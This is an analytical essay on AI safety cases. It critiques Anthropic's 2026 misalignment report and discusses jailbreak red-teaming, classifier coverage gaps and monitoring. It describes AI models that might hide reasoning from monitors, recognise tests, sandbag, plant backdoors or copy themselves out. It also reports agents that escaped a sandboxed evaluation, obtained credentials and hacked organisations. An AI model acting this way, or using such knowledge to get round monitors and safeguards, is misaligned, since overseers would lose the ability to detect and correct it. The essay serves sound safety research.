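A defeater can undermine a claim even when the tests cited for it are sound. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons went into service in May 2025, but that until April 2026 they did not run on one route into its models, which contractors used for 133 million chats. If a safety case had cited excellent test results to claim that the classifiers screened all traffic, the claim would have been false even if every result was correct. The defeater here is that the classifiers might be switched off on some route, and regularly checking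 every route would address it.

### Three lines of argument

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer can make into types, and AISI based its own safety case sketches on this scheme.

The simplest type of argument is inability, which means the model is not capable enough to cause the harm. The developer needs tests of the relevant abilities and good reason to think the testers elicited the model's best performance. The testers might retrain the model for the task, give it tools and allow it many attempts. If it still fails at easier versions of the task, the developer doesn't have to rely on the model's intentions or on safeguards.

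The argument weakens as models improve, because the margin shrinks and then the tests saturate. By February 2026 Anthropic's models had saturated most of its tests of autonomous work, and its judgement that they could not automate research rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR. A more capable model may also be better at recognising a test and underperforming on purpose, so a low score becomes harder to interpret.

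A developer can then argue control, meaning that its mitigations would stop the harm even if the model or a user attempted it. This argument needs evidence that the mitigations withstand deliberate attempts to beat them. Red-teamers test the mitigations against misuse by trying to get dangerous answers past the classifiers. To test them against a misaligned model, testers can instruct a model to attempt sabotage and count how often the monitors catch it. These results also hold only for a limited time, because a stronger model may get around the mitigations in a way the testers' model missed.

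The third type is trustworthiness, meaning that the model could cause the harm but won't. Evidence for this includes the model's behaviour in realistic tests, knowledge of what its training rewarded, and attempts to read its internal workings. Researchers also deliberately train misaligned models to test whether their methods detect the misalignment. Trustworthiness does little to rule out misuse, since an aligned model can still help a person who lies to it. It is also the hardest type to prove, because a misaligned model that detects it is being observed may act the same way as an aligned one.

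Clymer and colleagues add a fourth type of argument, deference, in which the developer relies on the judgement of AI advisers it has reason to believe. Most real cases mix the types, so a reader should work out which one the conclusion mainly depends on.

### Anthropic's eight claims

The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report contains all three types. It covers eight pathways to catastrophe for Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. These include a model holding back effort on safety research, planting backdoors in code for later models to use, copying itself out of the company, and interfering with another AI developer or a government.

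Anthropic calls a computation misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would object to it and it could influence the model's output. Anthropic sorts misalignment by whether the company already has reason to believe it exists ("known") and by how widely it occurs. Pervasive misalignment appears across a broad range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment appears only under conditions narrow enough that both can miss it. For each kind, Anthropic considers how likely it is, how much harm it would do, and how much of that harm the mitigations would not prevent.

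**Claim 1** is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. Anthropic's evidence is that the models do badly in tests of their ability to reason without writing the reasoning down, omit things from their written reasoning, disguise their actions, and choose when to misbehave. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but points out that this evidence comes from tests, and recognising a test would itself be a covert capability. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic itself acknowledges models may notice evaluations more consistently, and understand their monitoring better, than researchers believe.

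**Claim 2** is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Anthropic has seen its models misbehave, but attributes this to the models trying too hard to complete a task. It has found no sign of hidden schemes, though it says deliberate underperformance is inherently hard to detect. It had not yet reviewed the transcripts of a cybersecurity incident at AISI involving Mythos 5, so readers can't tell whether this latest example fits the pattern. Mowshowitz accepts the claim for catastrophic harm but suspects that Anthropic is too sure about what the models were trying to do.

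**Claim 3**, that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, has four supports:

- Anthropic has not found it in earlier models, which it trained in similar ways.
- When Anthropic deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the results were not subtle. It is less confident about this since July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test.
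- It is unlikely that training would produce a model that misbehaves in use without having shown similar behaviour during training.
- Anthropic's alignment assessment gave the problem many chances to appear, and it didn't.

Each support is weaker than the claim, which is reasonable only if the supports can fail separately. Suppose a model is badly misaligned, and each line of evidence has a one-in-four chance of missing it. If the misses are independent, all four lines miss it in one case in 256. If a single ability, such as hiding from observers, defeats all four, they all miss it in one case in four. All four of Anthropic's supports assume that serious misalignment would be visible, so their misses are less independent than a list of four suggests.

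Anthropic argues that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its alignment assessment. Mowshowitz replies that awareness would undermine it much more if the model were dangerously misaligned, which is the case the assessment is for. He also worries that a company that knows what it will measure tends to train for good results. Claude raised the same concern when it reviewed the chapter, and Anthropic printed that review in the report. Mowshowitz still agrees with Claim 3, because he thinks Anthropic would probably have noticed a problem that widespread.

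**Claim 4** is that the expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low. Anthropic is less confident in this claim because rare behaviour is easier to miss. It offers weaker versions of the support for Claim 3, along with an inability argument that a model would have to get too many things right to cause a catastrophe. Mowshowitz finds little support beyond "our experience suggests this". He also doubts that context-dependent misalignment is the milder kind, because the trigger could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it.

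**Claim 5**, on control, is that the mitigations would probably stop catastrophic harm from the misalignment in Claims 2 and 4. For harm that Anthropic could reverse, the argument has four steps: a model would probably have to try many times, many of the attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors, Anthropic would notice at least one, and it would then fix the problem. Anthropic gives evidence for each step, but the reader needs to judge how likely all four are to hold together. If each step had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all four hold would be about 66% (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

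The third link has already failed once in a comparable setting. Anthropic's models hacked three real organisations during misconfigured tests, and Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. Citing the episode, Mowshowitz asks whether Anthropic is sure it would notice. He describes 141,006 runs with unintended internet access, whereas a letter to the company from Rep. Casar's office gives that as the number of runs Anthropic reviewed, but his objection holds either way. He also questions whether dangerous behaviour would look different from the minor misbehaviour that Anthropic sees and tolerates. On irreversible harm, he is unconvinced that Anthropic could reliably stop a future model from copying itself outside the company's systems.

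**Claim 6** is that the mitigations are "somewhat likely" to stop harm from the unknown, pervasive misalignment described in Claim 3. Mowshowitz disagrees, arguing that a company that failed to detect such misalignment is unlikely to have stopped its effects. Anthropic puts little weight on this claim and relies instead on the misalignment being absent.

**Claim 7**, that the threat modelling is sufficient, gets about two pages. Anthropic says it has thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe and has a case against each of the eight pathways. Mowshowitz answers that handling eight known dangers shows little about a ninth, unless Anthropic designed its defences without having seen the eight, as in a held-out test. He also thinks some of the pathway arguments are promises. On backdoors, Anthropic writes that "we would invest the resources necessary if required", and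 he asks what event would require it. The list also leaves out harm that a model causes incidentally while pursuing something else, which is mostly what he saw in the events leading to the Hugging Face break-in.

**Claim 8** is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. Anthropic argues that a capable backdoor is difficult to plant undetected, and that few people able to do it would want a catastrophe. The argument about motives covers only people who intend the catastrophe, and Mowshowitz notes that someone could plant a flaw for a limited purpose and cause something much worse by accident.

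### If the models can hide

Claim 1 carries more weight than any of the others. Anthropic acknowledges, towards the end of the chapter, that many of its claims would fail if the models did have strong covert capabilities. Following its reasoning through the tree gives roughly this result:

| Claim | What is left if Claim 1 is false |
|---|---|
| 2. Known misalignment does little harm | The behaviour Anthropic has seen may still be harmless, but it may be only the part the models failed to hide |
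| 3. Unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | General expectations about what training produces, since finding nothing would prove little |
| 4. Unknown context-dependent misalignment does little harm | The argument that a catastrophe is too difficult to carry out, in a weaker form, because hiding is one of the difficulties |
| 5. Mitigations are likely to work | Barriers that don't depend on noticing anything, such as restrictions on copying model files |
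| 6. Mitigations are somewhat likely to work against pervasive misalignment | The same barriers, against a model that misbehaves much more often |
| 7. The threat modelling is sufficient | The list of pathways, without most of the evidence that they are closed |
| 8. Engineered misalignment is a low risk | The argument about motives |

Claims 2 to 4 are mostly about trustworthiness, and Claims 5 and 6 are about control. But Claim 1, that the models can't hide well enough, is an inability argument, so the chapter depends on a type of argument that weakens as models improve. Part of Claim 4 is also an inability argument, since it assumes that current models aren't capable enough to carry out a catastrophe. In the 2025 pilot report, Anthropic also argued from inability, citing its models' poor reliability and their weakness at deception. If models keep getting better at reasoning without writing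 it down, Anthropic will need other support for most of the tree.

The report lists the defeaters for Claim 1 far from the claim itself. Anthropic starts arguing for the claim on page 27, but waits until the limitations on page 67 to say that covert capabilities could be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than it believes. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic concedes versions of his objections at several points without changing its conclusions. That isn't entirely fair, because Anthropic rated the overall risk "low" although it thought the arguments probably supported "very low". But one adjustment at the end doesn't show the reader which doubt weakened which claim, or by how much.

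### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

A developer usually writes a safety case because it wants to release a system. The engineer Nancy Leveson's main criticism of safety cases, in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), was that people whose task is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest. She wanted them to try to show that the system is unsafe.

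A recent disaster supported her argument. In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people aboard died. BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod over the preceding years, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 found that the safety case had missed the fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for more than 30 years. He found that this assumption had turned the safety case into paperwork.

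Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces to keep using safety cases, but to make them shorter and have them written by people who knew the aircraft. He also wanted to call them "risk cases" so that authors would start from the danger. Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. Clymer and colleagues revived the term for something different, a case against the system that reviewers read alongside the developer's case for it. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, not to accompany them. They are right about the history, but it doesn't count against the new proposal. If someone other than the developer writes the case against the system, the proposal answers Leveson's criticism more directly than a change of title would.

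Feakins and colleagues report a similar criticism of safety cases for frontier AI from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks they have bad effects on how people reason and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development, and that critics are describing "paper safety", a rubber stamp that safety engineers also reject. This reply defends the ideal safety case better than it defends safety cases as they are done in practice. The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case had access to the same ideal, and had an independent adviser and a large military customer, but they still produced paper safety.

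Readers can partly correct for a one-sided document, and still learn from it, if they know which side it is on and ask how strong its case should have been. Mowshowitz did this with the August report. He assumed that Anthropic had presented the best arguments it could find, noticed that they were weaker than he had expected, and became modestly less confident that the risk was low.

### What safety engineers would change

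Feakins, Habli and Morgan argue, in a different criticism from Leveson's, that AI researchers borrowed the name and prestige of safety cases without most of the method. If nothing useful carries over from aviation or nuclear power, they say, the success of safety cases in those industries is no reason to use them for AI.

Their main objection is that most AI safety cases start after the developer has finished the model. These cases try to justify a deployment decision, and end up arguing that the model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft makers test how an engine copes with a bird strike, but such tests are one step among many. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made decisions throughout its design to reduce the danger. For AI, those decisions would include what to leave out of the training data, and whether to adopt an architecture that performs better but makes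 the model's reasoning harder to read. The safety case should begin with them and continue until the developer retires the model.

Feakins and colleagues also make some narrower objections. They think Clymer and colleagues' suggestion to turn good arguments into hard standards would remove the flexibility that makes a safety case worth writing. They also criticise researchers at AISI for implying that arguments about a company's organisation and culture suit only weak systems. They say a well-run organisation matters more when a model is more capable and opaque. Finally, they ask when a flaw becomes a hazard, and who decides. For example, if a developer has given a model subtly wrong goals, does that count as a hazard only once it could cost billions of dollars?

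Their worked example, in Goal Structuring Notation, starts from the goal that a frontier system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". Two hazardous events come under this goal: the model helps someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or it is deceptively aligned, meaning it appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing others. For each event, the argument covers the controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, and each control needs its own evidence.

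An example argument for the weapons hazard starts with the model's training data, which contains dangerous knowledge and is too large for all of it to be removed. The developer therefore trains the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. Some requests still get through, so the developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before answering. Whoever is responsible for the risk then decides whether to accept what remains, including the possibility that training on human feedback may have made the model more inclined to flatter its users.

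The example shows the order of work well, but it is basic. Its top goal has no number, so it doesn't define how much risk is acceptable. The evidence for deliberative alignment also comes from tests, in which OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that the technique cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Part of that improvement could have come from the model recognising that it was being tested.

Evidence from decisions made during development is more useful when a model can hide what it knows. If a developer removes most material on dangerous pathogens before training, its records of what it removed remain good evidence even if the model behaves differently under test. The model can't tamper with those records unless the developer lets it manage the data. The records don't prove that the model lacks the knowledge, because it may infer some of it from the remaining data.

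## Testing the safeguards against misuse

When a model knows enough to help someone build a weapon, the developer can no longer argue from inability. It has to show that its safeguards keep dangerous answers from the people who would use them. Before it can call those safeguards validated, it needs evidence of four things:

- They hold against an attacker who is skilled and keeps trying.
- They cover every route to the model, including resellers, the programming interface, and the developer's own staff and contractors.
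- The system the testers attacked is the one people use, with the same versions and settings.
- They will go on working as attackers find new methods and engineers change the system.

Anthropic acknowledged the first two items on the list when it launched Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, in June 2026, writing that coverage had to be broad and that the safeguards had to withstand sustained, sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Most published evidence concerns the first item. The second and third failed on the contractor route, which Anthropic left without biological classifiers for eleven months.

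### AISI's five steps

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) puts the work in this order:

1. State the requirement. A rule that users may not mount malicious cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from doing so. The developer also names the attackers it has in mind and the assumptions it is making.
2. List the safeguards. System safeguards stop people who have access from getting harmful answers, access safeguards keep attackers out altogether, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective. Protection against theft of the model is outside the scheme.
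3. Collect evidence, such as red-teaming of single safeguards or of the whole set, tests on fixed lists of requests, and automated attacks. Outsiders should either gather some of this evidence or assess it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks will appear after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough, and write down why.

The last step produces a document close to a redacted public safety case. AISI wants third parties to criticise it and sees value in publishing it, with redactions if necessary.

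Testing starts with defining what counts as a failure. SecurityBrief UK reports that Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 into four groups, each with its own response. The model should block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", which includes penetration testing. Penetration testers attack a company's systems at its request, so most are honest, but Anthropic has decided to refuse their requests anyway.

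### Misses and false alarms

A classifier can let a dangerous request through or block a harmless one. Suppose, with invented figures, that it blocks 980 of 1,000 dangerous test requests and 300 of 100,000 harmless ones. Its miss rate is 2% and its false-alarm rate is 0.3%. At those rates, on a day with 50 million requests, 50 of them dangerous, it will block about 49 of the dangerous requests and about 150,000 harmless ones. Only about one in 3,000 blocked requests is dangerous, so staff can't feasibly find the dangerous ones by reading every blocked request.

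The developer can improve either rate by moving the score at which the classifier blocks, but doing so worsens the other. A safety case therefore needs both rates, measured at the blocking score in use.

Engineers can rerun a fixed list of dangerous requests after every change to see whether the safeguards still work. The list is a poor guide to how the safeguards will perform against attackers, who can reword a blocked request until it gets through, so its miss rate is best treated as a minimum.

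When a classifier stops Fable 5 from answering, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. According to PureSource News, early data indicated that this happened in at most 5% of Fable 5 sessions. This figure is not a false-alarm rate, because a session can contain many requests and some of the blocks may have been justified.

For Fable 5.1, which followed in September, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at cyberattacks. Anthropic still reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though it said requests were blocked more often than with Claude Opus 5. Anthropic counts a blocked use as a false positive only if the classifier is not intended to block it, so a refused penetration tester doesn't count. Under that definition, a developer could expand the list of uses it intends to block and thereby reduce its false positives without changing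 the classifier.

Developers can also run their capability tests with the safeguards on. In Anthropic's June results, Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on skills such as writing exploits. Fable 5, with the classifiers on, scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because the classifiers kept passing the tasks to Opus 4.8. This is good evidence that the safeguards were on and detected the subject matter. It is weaker evidence that they would stop attackers, because attackers may disguise their requests and ordinary test tasks are not disguised.

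### Red teams and bug bounties

Red-teamers work hard to get past the safeguards. Developers hire some of them for their skill and attract others through bug bounties, which pay anyone who finds a flaw. Both groups mainly look for a universal jailbreak, because building a weapon usually means asking many questions, and an attacker without a universal jailbreak would have to beat the safeguards again for each question.

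Mowshowitz doubts that universal jailbreaks deserve so much attention. He argues that an attacker may be stuck on only one or two problems, so a single answer could make a large difference. If he is right, a developer that finds no universal jailbreak has ruled out misuse by attackers who need help throughout, but not by those who need only an answer or two.

A failed attack is informative only if the tester was good and was trying. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, set conditions for this:

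- The testers must be more competent on average than the novices they stand in for, with at least the same money, tools and information.
- Contractors get a bonus for beating the safeguards, and those who do much worse than their colleagues have to leave.
- No tester may own shares in the developer, because a shareholder gains when the model ships.
- The developer must not train its safeguards on the testers' attacks, beyond the repairs it would make in normal use. Otherwise the safeguards may become good at stopping those particular testers and nobody else.

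PureSource News reports that participants in the bug bounty for Fable 5's classifiers spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, and that outside security organisations also found none. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic said it had no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. The two results aren't directly comparable, because a jailbreak can be universal without being critical, or the reverse.

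A bounty for jailbreaks brings in a wider range of people than a hired team, but the developer doesn't know who chose not to take part. Someone with a working jailbreak may prefer to keep it or sell it elsewhere. Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer buy jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price drops to what a novice might pay.

Test results also depend on who does the testing. Mowshowitz noticed in Anthropic's August risk report that AISI was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels. If those other channels find no new jailbreaks, that is therefore only weak evidence that the safeguards work. Anthropic aims for its in-house red team to outperform its bug bounty participants by the time its models reach the automated-research threshold, but matching AISI would be a more demanding goal.

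When two teams search for jailbreaks separately, the overlap between their results gives a rough estimate of how many both missed. Suppose one team finds 12 jailbreaks, the other finds 10, and 4 are the same. The second team found 4 of the first team's 12, or a third, so its 10 are perhaps a third of the total, which would be 30. Together the teams have found 18, leaving about 12 undiscovered. The real number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones.

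The result also covers only the version that the team attacked. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, each tested several successive versions of the classifiers before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. This is a good way to improve a safeguard, but if the developer changes the classifier after the last round, it has to show that the old results still apply.

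Real-world misuse is the remaining source of evidence. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes abuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026. Such cases can prove that a safeguard failed. If a developer finds none, the safeguards may have stopped every attempt, or the developer may have failed to detect the ones that succeeded.

### What 300 failed attempts prove

Suppose testers make 300 attempts to get a dangerous answer, and all of them fail. If each attempt had the same chance p of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance of 300 failures would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 1%. If the true success rate were higher than this, more than 95% of such 300-attempt tests would include at least one success, so 1% is the "95% upper bound". When n attempts all fail and n is large, the bound is about 3/n, which comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ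 = 0.05 for p.

A 1% chance per attempt adds up because attackers can try repeatedly. At that rate, someone who makes 69 attempts has an even chance of succeeding at least once, and someone who makes 300 has a 95% chance. The test therefore offers little reassurance about an attacker who is as persistent as the testers were. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the testers would have to make three million attempts without succeeding.

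The same reasoning applies to hours of testing. A thousand hours without a universal jailbreak are compatible with a rate of three discoveries per thousand hours, or one every 333 hours. That is about eight weeks of full-time work for one person, or 20 minutes each for a thousand hobbyists of similar skill.

These bounds are optimistic, because attempts are rarely independent. If ten testers each try one idea in 30 wordings, they make 300 attempts but test only ten ideas. In the worst case, where all wordings of an idea succeed or fail together, ten failed ideas give an upper bound of about 26% for the share of such ideas that work.

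Attackers' chance of success rises over repeated attempts because they learn from each refusal and change their approach. Once they find a method that works, they can reuse it or post it online, and the next hundred requests may all succeed. The average success rate in a test can therefore be low even when one method works nearly every time.

Developers can make a different error when they layer safeguards. Suppose an input classifier and an output classifier, tested separately, each stop 300 out of 300 attacks, which supports a bound of about 1% on each one's miss rate. The developer might multiply the two bounds and claim that at most one attack in 10,000 gets past both. Showing that directly would take about 30,000 failed attacks on the combined system, 50 times as many as the developer ran. The multiplication is valid only if getting past one classifier doesn't make an attack more likely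 to get past the other. If whatever fools one also fools the other, the bound is still 1%. Classifiers trained on similar examples may well share blind spots, so the developer should test the layers together.

Readers can still use 3/n to catch overclaiming. A developer that reports 50 failed attempts can't claim a success rate below about 6% on that evidence, even if the test was otherwise ideal.

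### How fast the developer repairs a hole

Since testers won't find every jailbreak, the developer also has to find and fix new ones after release. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours with the jailbreaks it has learned about. To test this process, it takes a known jailbreak, writes several variations and gives each to a different red-teamer. If the fix stops only the original wording, the red-teamers will soon get through again.

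Developers usually measure repair time from when they learn of a problem, which leaves out any time attackers had to exploit it before then. The Next Web reports that in April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors at its data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. They had used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview without its blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, but the route had been open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview had been reachable for about two of them.

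Outsiders who report jailbreaks don't always get a quick response. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Adam Gleave complains that developers listen but dispute how severe a finding is, set the timetable for repairs themselves and don't promise to act. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of these developers, so he sees the process from the inside and also has an interest in changing it. A safety case could address his complaint by reporting how many reports arrived, how long each vulnerability had existed and how long the repair took.

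### From red-team hours to expected harm

In a well-run red-team exercise, testers might need 40 hours to get 20 dangerous answers, but the developer still has to judge whether that is enough to protect people. Clymer and colleagues try to assess this by estimating how many people attempting misuse would give up before they succeeded.

The example concerns novices with less than $30,000 and little relevant experience, who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Specialists write a representative set of dangerous requests. Each red-teamer then tries to get answers to these requests despite the safeguards, and the developer scores every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's). This produces a curve for each red-teamer that relates time spent evading the safeguards to requests answered.

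The developer tests account bans separately, because red-teamers who keep losing their accounts have less time to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer bans nobody but adds time to a tester's score whenever that tester would have been banned. To measure how much time to add, a second team tries to get new accounts past the identity checks.

The yearly risk in any scenario is then

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

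where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the expected harm from a successful one, f(t) describes how long novices are willing to keep going, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The model's uplift is R with the protected model minus R with no model at all.

The red-team results enter through p(t). Suppose a novice with the unprotected model asks Q useful questions a day and has asked r of them, which takes r/Q days. If evading the safeguards for those r questions takes another E(r) days, then

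p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

In other words, the safeguards delay the novice but don't otherwise change his chances of success. For example, if he asks the unprotected model two questions a day, he gets through 60 in 30 days. If evading the safeguards adds 60 days, he gets equally far with the protected model by day 90.

The following table continues this example, with invented figures throughout and two days of evasion for every day of useful work.

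| Novice gives up after | Share of novices | Chance of success without the model | With the unprotected model | With the protected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 70% | 0 | 1% | 0 |
| 90 days | 25% | 0.1% | 5% | 1% |
| 180 days | 5% | 1% | 10% | 3% |

Weighted by the shares, the average success rate per attempt is 0.075% without the model, 2.45% with the unprotected model and 0.4% with the protected one. With ten attempts a year and 100 deaths per success, the expected deaths a year are 0.75, 24.5 and 4. The protected model's uplift is 3.25 expected deaths a year, compared with 23.75 for the unprotected one. If the developer had set its risk threshold at 5 expected deaths a year, it could release the protected model.

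Some of the inputs are guesses. If 15% of novices, rather than 5%, would persist for 180 days, with correspondingly fewer giving up after 30, the uplift rises to 5.25 and the model fails. No red-team result would reveal this, because it depends on how long would-be attackers persist, which the paper estimates from a survey of specialists.

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They say that some of its assumptions are false, but that a developer can make all of them conservative. The model assumes, for example, that AI affects the risk only through the time an attempt takes, and that attempts are independent, which stops being true when someone posts a jailbreak that helps every novice at once. They think an uncertain model is generally better than none, and that seems right as long as the developer shows how the result changes with the guesses. They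 also accept that the method doesn't suit harms that need only a few requests or a few days, which is a serious limit if Mowshowitz is right that one answer could be enough.

Developers can also use their model to estimate how quickly they would have to react if the safeguards failed. They simulated a universal jailbreak suddenly making the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices need time to make use of the jailbreak. The developer in the paper promises to correct a dangerous deployment within one month of identifying the problem, by improving the safeguards or restricting access, which leaves about two months to identify it.

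The argument assumes that the safeguards stay in place. The paper supports this with the developer's commitments and the observation that nobody outside the company seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. In May 2025, the month the paper appeared, Anthropic first deployed models with blocking biological classifiers, but a setting inside the company kept those classifiers off on one route.

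### The eleven-month gap

According to The Next Web's account of the August 2026 risk report, traffic from Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers, carried a flag intended only for internal use until April 2026. The flag stopped the classifiers from blocking anything and switched off logging, so traffic that should have raised an alarm "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms".

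About 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations, not just rate a fixed set of answers. Outside vendors vetted them, and many vendors lacked screening that would have stopped even the less capable attackers in Anthropic's threat models. Anthropic concedes in a footnote that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, for instance as a red-teamer.

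Because there were no logs, Anthropic had to go back to the transcripts. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent during the period and flag harmful biological content. The search narrowed the transcripts as follows:

| Transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 1,197 |
| From Anthropic's own teams on the same platforms | 757 |
| From deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 |
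| Remaining | 62 |

Staff read all 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations with potential dual use. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. Clubic (2026) gives the same counts but links the gap to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched two months after the gap closed.

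The search suggests that large-scale misuse is unlikely, but one weakness is that it can't find misuse that Sonnet 5 didn't flag. Anthropic could help readers estimate Sonnet 5's miss rate by publishing the share of red-teaming transcripts it flagged, since people were known to be deliberately asking dangerous questions in those exercises.

The sample of 30 transcripts is also small, and it comes from the group that matters most, because Anthropic named a red-teaming job as a plausible way in for an attacker, and anyone who used it would have left transcripts that looked like red-teaming. If the 30 came from the 378 flagged transcripts and none were bad, there could still be up to about 35 bad ones among the rest, at the 95% confidence level. Reading all 378 would have been little work compared with searching 133 million exchanges.

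Anthropic wrote that the discovery implied "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It also raised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low".

### Why testing the classifier couldn't find it

Anthropic's February risk report described its classifiers as "assessed via bug bounties and other red teaming". By then, contractors' requests had been bypassing the classifiers for nine months. Bug bounty participants attack the product the developer gives them, and the classifiers were running on that product. The classifiers could therefore have blocked every dangerous request in every test while contractors' requests still went straight to the model.

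More testing of the same kind wouldn't have helped. Even if a developer had run three million failed attacks and brought the bound down to one in a million, that bound would apply only to traffic that passes through the classifier. The contractor route had no classifier, so the success rate for getting past it there was 100%. Mowshowitz similarly argues that when someone is reported to have got "around" a classifier, there is a good chance that they avoided it entirely.

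The February report also listed manual vetting of users Anthropic exempts from the classifiers. The flag had in effect exempted 50,000 more people, but nobody had decided to exempt them, so nobody was responsible for vetting them. Anthropic now says that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

Finding the gap would have required a different kind of test. It starts with a list of every route to the model and every setting that can disable a safeguard. On each route, the developer can regularly send a harmless message that the classifier is instructed to block, and raise an alarm if the model answers. The message has to come from an ordinary account on that route, because a test account without the internal-use flag would have met a working classifier and the test would have passed.

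A developer can also compare how many answers the model gave on each route with how many the classifier checked. If the model gave a million answers on a route and the classifier checked none, something is wrong. The lack of alerts in the logs for eleven months could also have revealed the gap. On a dashboard, this looks the same as a period without attacks, but red-teamers were sending dangerous requests through the contractor platforms, so a working classifier would have produced regular alerts.

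Checks like these take little effort compared with 1,000 hours of expert red-teaming, and a developer can publish the results with little risk. It could state how many routes it has, how many it checked in the past month, and how long any failure lasted, without helping anyone get past a classifier. Anthropic said it disclosed its failures partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gaps. As of August, The Next Web had found no comparable disclosure from Anthropic's rivals.

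## Testing alignment, containment and monitoring

Classifiers, account checks and jailbreak repairs protect against misuse by users. A developer also needs mitigations against harmful actions that its own models sometimes take without being asked, often to finish a task. These mitigations need different evidence because a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it, whereas a classifier works the same way whether a request comes from a red-teamer or a criminal. Unlike misuse by outsiders, this harm can also occur before any release, since a model still in training may already be running code on the company's computers. A safety case that covers only the launch therefore comes too late.

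### Four layers and three stages

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI groups its protections into four layers. Alignment lowers the chance that the model attempts something harmful. Sandboxing limits what the model can reach by confining it to an isolated computing environment. Blocking safeguards stop particular actions before they take effect, and monitoring checks the model's actions and reasoning for problems so that people can intervene.

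During research, when OpenAI trains and tests a model, it can't yet be confident that the model is aligned and relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring. In internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, the model can then reach more of the internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure, so OpenAI relies more on alignment, system-level safeguards and real-time monitoring. In external deployment, customers get the model, and OpenAI again relies on alignment and system-level controls.

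A model has to pass a safety review before each new stage, and some of the earlier evidence stops being relevant once it moves on. A sandbox that held throughout training shows little about what the model will do once it can read staff messages and change code. A public safety case should therefore state which stage each result comes from. It should also name who approved each move to a new stage, because OpenAI says only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions.

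### Isolation that nobody had checked

In July 2026, agents running on an internal OpenAI research model escaped a cybersecurity evaluation that OpenAI believed it had cut off from the internet. According to Diario TI's Spanish-language report *OpenAI*, they coordinated, ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained credentials there. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

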